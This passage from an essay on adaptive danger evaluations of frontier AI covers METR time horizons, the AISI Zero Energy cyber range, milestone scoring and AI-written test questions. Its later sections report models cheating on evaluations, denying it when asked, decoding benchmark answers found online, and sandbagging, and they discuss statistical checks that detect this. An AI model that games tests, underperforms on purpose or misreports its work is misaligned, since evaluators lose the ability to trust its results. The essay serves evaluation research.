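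METR's estimates became much less precise before they stopped being usable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval extends 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above it. A ceiling on task difficulty makes the interval lopsided because many shorter tasks can rule out a low ability, but very few long ones can rule out a high one.

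METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026 and warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had too few hard tasks, and more runs would not have solved that problem. METR already made six runs per task, about 1,000 per model, and spent a week or two on each model, including time for reviewers to look for cheating. The version of the chart that Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed ends with Mythos.

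The replacement came on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 1.3 doublings above the old 16-hour limit.

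At that pace, a suite whose hardest tasks are two steps above the best model runs out of headroom in about seven months. A task builder who relied on forecasts from the start of the year would have aimed too low. In January, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of 2026, and a 20 percent chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that they fell short of human performance when scoring philosophical arguments, for example. A single time horizon for software tasks would not reveal this weakness or show whether weak judgment limited a model's ability to cause a particular kind of harm.

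The update also includes a capability index, the MCI. Epoch AI's index, which is better known, draws on nearly 40 benchmarks and can compare two models that never took the same test. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the result as "saturation-proof".

That is true as long as some benchmark is still hard for the best models and the old tests can be linked to the new ones. Models with mixed results on both suites provide that link. If every model either solves all of the old suite or fails all of the new one, the results show that the new suite is harder but not by how much. Links can also be lost over time as older models become unavailable. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), when METR changed suites in January, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available. An evaluator who expects to replace a suite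 should therefore keep a few older models running and test them on the new tasks before the old tasks become useless.

### Difficulty without human timings

Evaluators also need to know how difficult the harder tasks are, but human timings become scarce for these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that even in METR's January suite, 29 percent of the tasks had no valid human time, so METR used an expert's estimate for those. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* reports that it was impossible to get any human timings for a benchmark called Mirror Code. Few people will now do a long software task without AI help, so timing them without it measures an unnatural way of working.

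That essay proposes measuring a task by its combined cost in human and AI labour. A task that takes ten hours of a programmer's time at $100 an hour and $200 of agent use costs $1,200. Testers can then work however they like. In a threshold search, however, a cut point of $1,200 would mark a harder task each year, because the same task costs less as agents improve. The evaluator would have to tie the cut point to prices and tools on a fixed date.

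*BRIDGE* (2026) takes another approach that needs no new human timings. It estimates each task's difficulty by fitting an item response theory model to AI models' results, then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours. On the benchmarks that had timings, difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time. If 4-hour tasks have a difficulty of 2 and 16-hour tasks have a difficulty of 4, the method would put an untimed task with a difficulty of 3 at about 8 hours. The researchers used it to estimate human times for the software repairs in SWE-bench and the attack tasks in CyBench.

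The method works best on tasks that some models solve and others fail. Like any calibration based on results, it can't rate the difficulty of tasks that no model has solved, and by the time a model solves them, the warning may be late. For those tasks, an expert's estimate is probably still the best starting point, though it has a wide margin of error.

Human timings for the hardest tasks may be biased as well as scarce. ErnestScribbler points out that if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. This is the only bias that the re-analysis could not test and that might change METR's doubling time. It would also shift a cut point near the top of the scale.

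### Zero Energy

In cybersecurity, models reached the limit of what the AI Security Institute's tests could measure. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has no planted way in, unlike earlier ranges.

Designing, building and securing it took five months, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The results came out on 1 December:

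| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026)). The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models worked without human help, and they built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

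AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests under conditions that favoured the attacker. The models' cyber safeguards were disabled, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than the designers intended. Disabling safeguards is right for measuring capability, but the missing defenders and extra access make the successes weaker evidence of how the models would perform against a well-run company. The institute still concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

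The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The five months of building time alone made that difficult. If ability at network attacks rises as fast as METR's software horizon, it gains 1.4 steps in that time. If the best model when building began would have solved the range half the time, the best model when the range opens would solve it 80 percent of the time.

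Adaptive selection could also have saved little money here. Twelve runs at the median price come to about $2,000, which is trivial next to the cost of five months of specialist work. When tasks are this hard to build and this cheap to run, statistics is more useful for deciding which task to build than which to run.

For a threshold search, the most worrying result in the table is the jump from no successes to all successes. Someone who relied on Zero Energy alone would have recorded GPT-5.6 Sol as below the threshold, perhaps correctly, and would have discovered the crossing only after it had happened. The size of the jump is also uncertain. Ten failures in ten runs are consistent with a success rate as high as 26 percent, and eleven successes in eleven runs with a rate as low as 76 percent. With a discrimination of 1, those rates are only 2.2 steps apart, but the true gap could be several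 times as large. Testing on ranges of intermediate difficulty would narrow the estimate.

### Partial credit

Evaluators can also get some warning from failed runs. Breaking into a network takes many steps, so steady improvement on each step can produce a sudden jump in how often the whole attack succeeds. The table below assumes an attack with 32 steps, the number in The Last Ones. It also assumes that the steps are equally hard and independent, and that a run ends at the first failure.

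| Chance of success per step | Chance of completing the network | Average steps completed | Chance of at least one full success in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | under 1% | 4 | under 1% |
| 90% | 3% | 9 | 29% |
| 95% | 19% | 15 | 88% |
| 99% | 72% | 27 | over 99% |

A model whose success rate per step rises from 80 to 90 percent will probably still show no complete attack in ten runs, but its average progress more than doubles. An evaluator who records milestones would see the change one or two models earlier than one who records only complete attacks. Phuong and colleagues found in 2024 that measuring partial progress can reveal capabilities ordinary benchmarks might overlook, according to *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025).

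Milestones give less warning when one step is much harder than the rest. A model and its successor may both get through 20 steps and stop at the same obstacle every time, until a later model gets past it and completes the whole attack. To see beyond the obstacle, the evaluator can start some runs partway through, with the access an attacker would have gained by then. These runs show which single step still protects the network, and therefore how much would change if a model learned to do it. The setup error in Zero Energy did something similar by accident.

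A network without a planted route is harder to divide into milestones, because nobody knows in advance which steps an attacker will take. On Zero Energy, the Astra models found attack paths that AISI had not planted. A checklist of expected techniques would have missed some of that progress. Milestones work better when they are based on what the attacker controls, such as a first machine, an administrator's account or the target system, regardless of the route taken.

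Milestones from one run are also closely related, so completing 20 steps doesn't count as succeeding at 20 separate tasks. The evaluator can use milestones to forecast and to choose where to test next, while still counting whole runs for the stopping rule.

Cost can also help distinguish models once every run succeeds. Both Astra models have a perfect score on Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost about two-fifths as much as its predecessor's. At the earlier rough figure of 0.5 to 0.65 steps of ability per doubling of effort, that difference is worth about 0.7 to 0.9 steps. The estimate is crude because prices per token can differ between models, but success rates alone show no difference. The same data also show what success rates would be under a tighter budget, at which a strong model would again fail some of the time.

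### Writing harder tasks on demand

If people can't build hard tasks fast enough, AI models might help. Expert-written questions can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each. Brown and colleagues instead had one language model, the evaluator agent, search for questions that another, the target, gets wrong. The search runs in a loop:

1. The target answers an existing set of questions, and the program saves its answers and reasoning.
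2. The evaluator agent reads a sample of right and wrong answers, proposes a weakness that might explain the errors, and writes a new question to test it.
3. A strong judge model checks that the question is correct, relevant and difficult. A separate filter removes questions too similar to earlier ones.
4. The target answers the new question, and the result helps the evaluator agent refine its idea of the weakness.

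The judge rejected 40 to 70 percent of the proposed questions, depending on the subject, and the similarity filter removed another 20 to 50 percent. Without that filter, the agent could find one weakness and ask about it repeatedly, which would make the target look much worse than it is.

The new questions were considerably harder than the originals. In a test of whether models' probability forecasts are consistent with each other, inconsistency scores were about twice as high on the new questions. The evaluator agent wrote harder legal questions when it knew which answers the target had got wrong. A set of 40 questions took about a million input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, which would cost roughly $10 at the illustrative price used earlier.

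Questions written to defeat a strong model usually defeated weaker ones too, which suggests they were hard in general and didn't just exploit one model's quirks. In the forecasting test, however, questions aimed at OpenAI's o1-mini were unusually easy for much weaker models. Brown and colleagues suspect o1-mini is a poor forecaster.

These results show that the method is useful for finding weaknesses, but its scores are a poor measure of ability because they depend heavily on which model writes the questions. In the forecasting test, GPT-4o's inconsistency was 0.33 when Llama 3.1 70B wrote the questions and 0.62 when DeepSeek-R1 did.

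Selecting tasks because a model failed them also makes the model look weaker than it is. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of solving each of 50 new tasks and an even chance of solving each of another 50, so its overall success rate is 70 percent. The evaluator runs each task once and keeps the 30 or so that the model fails, about 5 from the first group and 25 from the second. The model's score on the kept tasks is therefore zero. If it attempts them again, it will solve about 57 percent, because many of the failures were bad luck. That is still below 70 percent, because the kept tasks are harder on average than the full set. An evaluator who treated the kept tasks as typical would place the model about 0.6 steps too low based on the second attempt, and far lower based on the first. In a danger evaluation, this error could lead the evaluator to clear a model that has crossed the threshold.

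Faulty tasks cause the same bias, because a model can fail them for reasons unrelated to ability. Brown and colleagues print an example question about the shape of falling raindrops that has two options labeled C and at least two defensible answers. To check quality, 20 people reviewed 20 of the generated questions. The majority agreed with the judge model on every question, but the reviewers agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time on average.

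Writing questions is also much easier than designing a good agent task. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Joining easy tasks together doesn't make a hard task either, because the parts of a hard task depend on each other. METR points out that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour problems, since a person could hand them out to a thousand colleagues.

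An evaluator can still use generated tasks in a threshold search by separating task selection from measurement. Experts would first specify the skill and approximate difficulty, then approve each task without seeing whether the model under test had solved it. Other models would attempt the approved tasks to calibrate them. The model under test would then be tested afresh, and no earlier result would count towards the verdict. If all the calibration models fail a task, it can stay in the bank with an expert's estimate of its difficulty. It can't yet support a precise ability estimate, but if the model under test solved it, that would be a good reason to run more tests at that level.

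## When answers do not reflect ability

The methods described so far treat a success as a sign of ability and a failure as a sign of its absence. With AI models, either inference can be wrong. An adaptive test is more vulnerable to these errors than a fixed set of tasks, because its result rests on fewer runs and each result is used to choose the next task.

### False failures and false successes

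Refusals can cause false failures, so evaluators try to remove them during elicitation. Developers' caution during training can have a similar effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of METR's original tasks of 2 to 4 hours. *How to game the METR plot* guesses that this was because there were only six such tasks, most came from cybersecurity contests, and developers were wary of cybersecurity skills in early 2025. If so, a gap in one subject looked like a limit on the length of task the model could do.

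Contamination lets a model pass a task without having the ability the task is meant to test. The model may remember the solution because the task or its answer was in its training data, and an agent with internet access can look up a solution during the run. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent relies on information it would not have in the realistic setting. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online.

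In a danger evaluation, contamination mostly causes false alarms, but it can also cause misses. If the models used for calibration memorised a task, its estimated difficulty will be too low. A new model that has never seen the task and fails it will then look weaker than it is.

Cheating, in which the model exploits a fault in the test or breaks the task's rules, also produces false successes. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for this behaviour tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked, the models did not reliably admit it.

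In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 CyBench tasks. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but 26.1 percent without cheating. With a discrimination of 1, that difference corresponds to 0.7 steps of ability. An earlier NIST audit found cheating in only 0.3 percent of CyBench logs. Kouremetis gave the agents web search, which probably explains part of the difference in cheating between the two studies.

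The last possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Ecosystem* lists this as the main way a benchmark fails when regulators use the score to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, because there is then a reason to score low.

### How early errors steer the test

Suppose a model of ability 5 starts with two false failures. It refuses the first task, and a faulty grader rejects its correct answer to the second. It succeeds at every task after that. The evaluator uses the seven tasks with a discrimination of 1, a cut point of 4, and the earlier prior, in which abilities from 2 to 6 are equally likely. For each new task, the evaluator picks the one whose difficulty is closest to the model's average ability under the current probabilities.

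| Run | Task | Result | Probability that the model has crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 60% |
| 1 | 16 hours | False failure | 36% |
| 2 | 8 hours | False failure | 15% |
| 3 | 8 hours | Success | 27% |
| 4 | 8 hours | Success | 42% |
| 5 | 8 hours | Success | 58% |
| 6 | 16 hours | Success | 77% |
| 7 | 16 hours | Success | 89% |
| 8 | 16 hours | Success | 95% |

After the false failures, the test moves to easier tasks, where a success is weaker evidence. The model then needs four successes to bring the probability back above 60 percent and six to bring it to 95 percent, and a model of ability 5 has only a 27 percent chance of six in a row. If the first two results had been successes, the probability would already have been 97 percent. If the test had stayed on 16-hour tasks throughout, two successes would have brought the probability back above 60 percent.

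A fixed battery would record the same two failures, but it would also include the 32- and 64-hour tasks, which the adaptive test in the table never runs. A success on either of those tasks would suggest that something had gone wrong.

The stopping rule also affects how well later runs correct for early false failures. In the earlier example of Wald's test, with boundaries of three and five, two false failures at the start raise the chance of missing a model of ability 5 from 0.6 percent to 5 percent and lengthen the average test from 6 runs to 12. With the boundaries a developer might prefer, five and three, the same false failures raise the chance of a miss from 5 percent to 37 percent.

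All this assumes that the cause of the false failures goes away after the second run. If the model instead refuses 40 percent of tasks throughout, it will appear slightly below the cut point, and more runs will only make the evaluator more confident of that.

### Scoring runs in which the model cheated

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). The margins of error are wide, and rates on dangerous tasks could be quite different.

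How the evaluator scores runs that involve cheating hardly matters at the low end, but it can determine the verdict at the high end. The next table shows the ability an evaluator would infer from many runs on 16-hour tasks if the model cheats equally often on every task, always gets a passing result when it cheats, and otherwise performs at its true ability.

| True ability | Share of runs with cheating | Estimate if cheating counts as failure | Estimate if cheating counts as success |
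|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 62.8% | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 62.8% | 3.0 | 6.2 |

With the cut point at 4, counting cheating as success wrongly classifies the weaker model as dangerous, and counting it as failure classifies the stronger model as safe.

METR has had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR uses software and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them and decide the scores. METR (2026) said in June that its standard rule is to count cheating attempts as failures. Under that rule, the model had a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 40. When METR counted the attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. A cut point of 16 hours would be above the first estimate and below the other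 two.

METR considered none of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model's software abilities were not far beyond the state of the art.

Discarding the runs would recover the true ability in the invented example. But a model may cheat mostly on tasks that it can't solve honestly, in which case the remaining runs overstate its ability. Discarding also removes data where it is scarcest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left METR with no results on several informative long tasks.

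For a threshold decision, the evaluator can score the results twice, first counting all cheating as failure and then counting it all as success. If both scores give the same verdict, the scoring rule doesn't matter. If they disagree, the evaluator should close the loophole and run the tasks again, and shouldn't clear the model in the meantime. Marking cheating as failure makes sense for tracking honest performance over time, but as a default in a danger evaluation it makes the evaluator more likely to miss that a model has crossed the threshold. Cyberattack evaluations call for extra caution because an agent that breaks into the grading system has shown some of the skill under test.

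### Checking whether the answers fit together

Psychometricians check for suspicious results with person-fit statistics, which measure how well a test taker's pattern of answers fits any single level of ability. Someone who fails easy questions and passes hard ones may have cheated or answered carelessly.

Suppose two models each attempt the seven tasks once. One solves the four easiest and fails the rest. The other fails the 1-, 2- and 64-hour tasks and solves the four in between. Both have four successes, so the Rasch model estimates an ability of about 3.5 for both. But under the Rasch model, the second pattern is about 3,000 times less probable than the first at any ability level.

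A common person-fit statistic, *l*<sub>z</sub>, compares the log-likelihood of the observed answers with its expected value and divides by the standard deviation. With a discrimination of 1, it simplifies to

*l*<sub>z</sub> = Σ(*y* − *P*)(θ − *d*) / √(Σ*P*(1 − *P*)(θ − *d*)²),

where *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the sums run over all the tasks. Failing a task far below the model's ability makes the top of the fraction more negative, and so does passing one far above it. The first model scores about +1.0 and the second about −4.7.

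Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this statistic on 196 items from HarmBench, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests. They prompted models to act more cautiously than usual, either on every item or only on some. They set the cutoff so that it would also flag 10 percent of unaltered models.

| Where the model changed its behaviour | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| One category of harm | 90% |
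| Only when a trigger appeared | 97% |
| Every item | 35% |

A model that changes its behaviour everywhere looks much like an ordinary model of a different ability, so its answers are still consistent with one another. To catch these cases, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated each model's ability from 40 items and compared the result with that model's record. This flagged 84 percent of these cases, and the two checks together caught 94 to 97 percent of cases of every kind.

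These results are encouraging, but the experiment differs from a danger evaluation in several ways. Each rate is based on about 30 cases, all produced by prompting, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expect models trained to vary their behaviour to be harder to catch. Extra caution also *raises* scores on a refusal benchmark, so the experiment shows that the checks can detect altered behaviour, but not necessarily a hidden capability.

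A false positive rate of 10 percent is also high if underperformance is rare. If one model in 50 underperforms selectively and the check catches 90 percent of those, only about 16 percent of the models it flags will actually be underperforming. Evaluators therefore have reason to investigate a flagged model further, but they can't clear a model just because the check didn't flag it.

Adaptive testing makes the person-fit check even weaker. An ideal adaptive test gives tasks whose difficulty equals the model's ability. Then θ − *d* is zero for every task, the numerator and denominator of the fraction are both zero, and every pattern of answers is equally probable. To detect odd patterns, the evaluator has to include some tasks much easier or harder than the model's level, even though they add little information about ability.

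Comparing a model with its own record is not possible for a new model, which has no record. The comparison also cannot detect a model that has underperformed since its first test, because its results would match its record. The record has to come from the same system. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one model, accessed through an online service, answered 33.6 percent of TruthfulQA items differently than it had two months earlier, when ordinary variation would account for about 2 percent.

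Another approach is to vary the setting. *Playing Dumb* describes biosecurity questions that each come in two forms, one like an exam and one like a casual request. The accuracy of frontier models prompted to underperform differed by more than 50 percent between the two forms. This check doesn't need a history, but it depends on the model treating the casual form as an ordinary request.

### Protecting the task bank

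The tasks an adaptive test uses most are the most likely to leak, and a developer can train towards them even if they don't leak. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's tasks were public, so a developer could raise its models' time horizons by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to.

Exam boards protect their questions partly by capping the share of candidates who see any one question. If each test uses 10 tasks at the cut point and no task may appear in more than a quarter of tests, the bank needs at least 40 such tasks. That is feasible for question sets but not for simulated networks that take months to build.

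Limiting how often each task is used also works less well for AI models than for people, because a leaked exam question helps only the candidates who hear about it, while a task that enters a model's training data helps every copy of that model. Evaluators may therefore do better to retire a task after a few uses, or as soon as anyone publishes a solution.

Fresh, private tasks are a stronger defence. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. METR also uses some private tasks, and it tests open models through outside providers only if those providers retain no data. New tasks can also reveal a leak. A model that solves 16 of 20 old tasks but only 8 of 20 new ones of the same estimated difficulty may have trained on the old ones, since chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about 2 percent of the time. The difficulty estimates for the new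 tasks could still be wrong, so the evaluator should check whether earlier models show the same gap.

Exam boards also give every candidate some of the same questions, so that they can compare groups who otherwise saw different ones. A fixed core of tasks would allow the same comparison between AI models, and if it ran from easy to hard, it would provide the range of difficulty that person-fit statistics need. In the seven-task example, a core of one 2-hour, one 16-hour and one 64-hour task would have given the wrongly failed model a hard task early on. Because every model sees the core tasks, they are the most exposed in the bank. The evaluator should therefore replace a few of them each round and keep enough of the old ones to link results between rounds.
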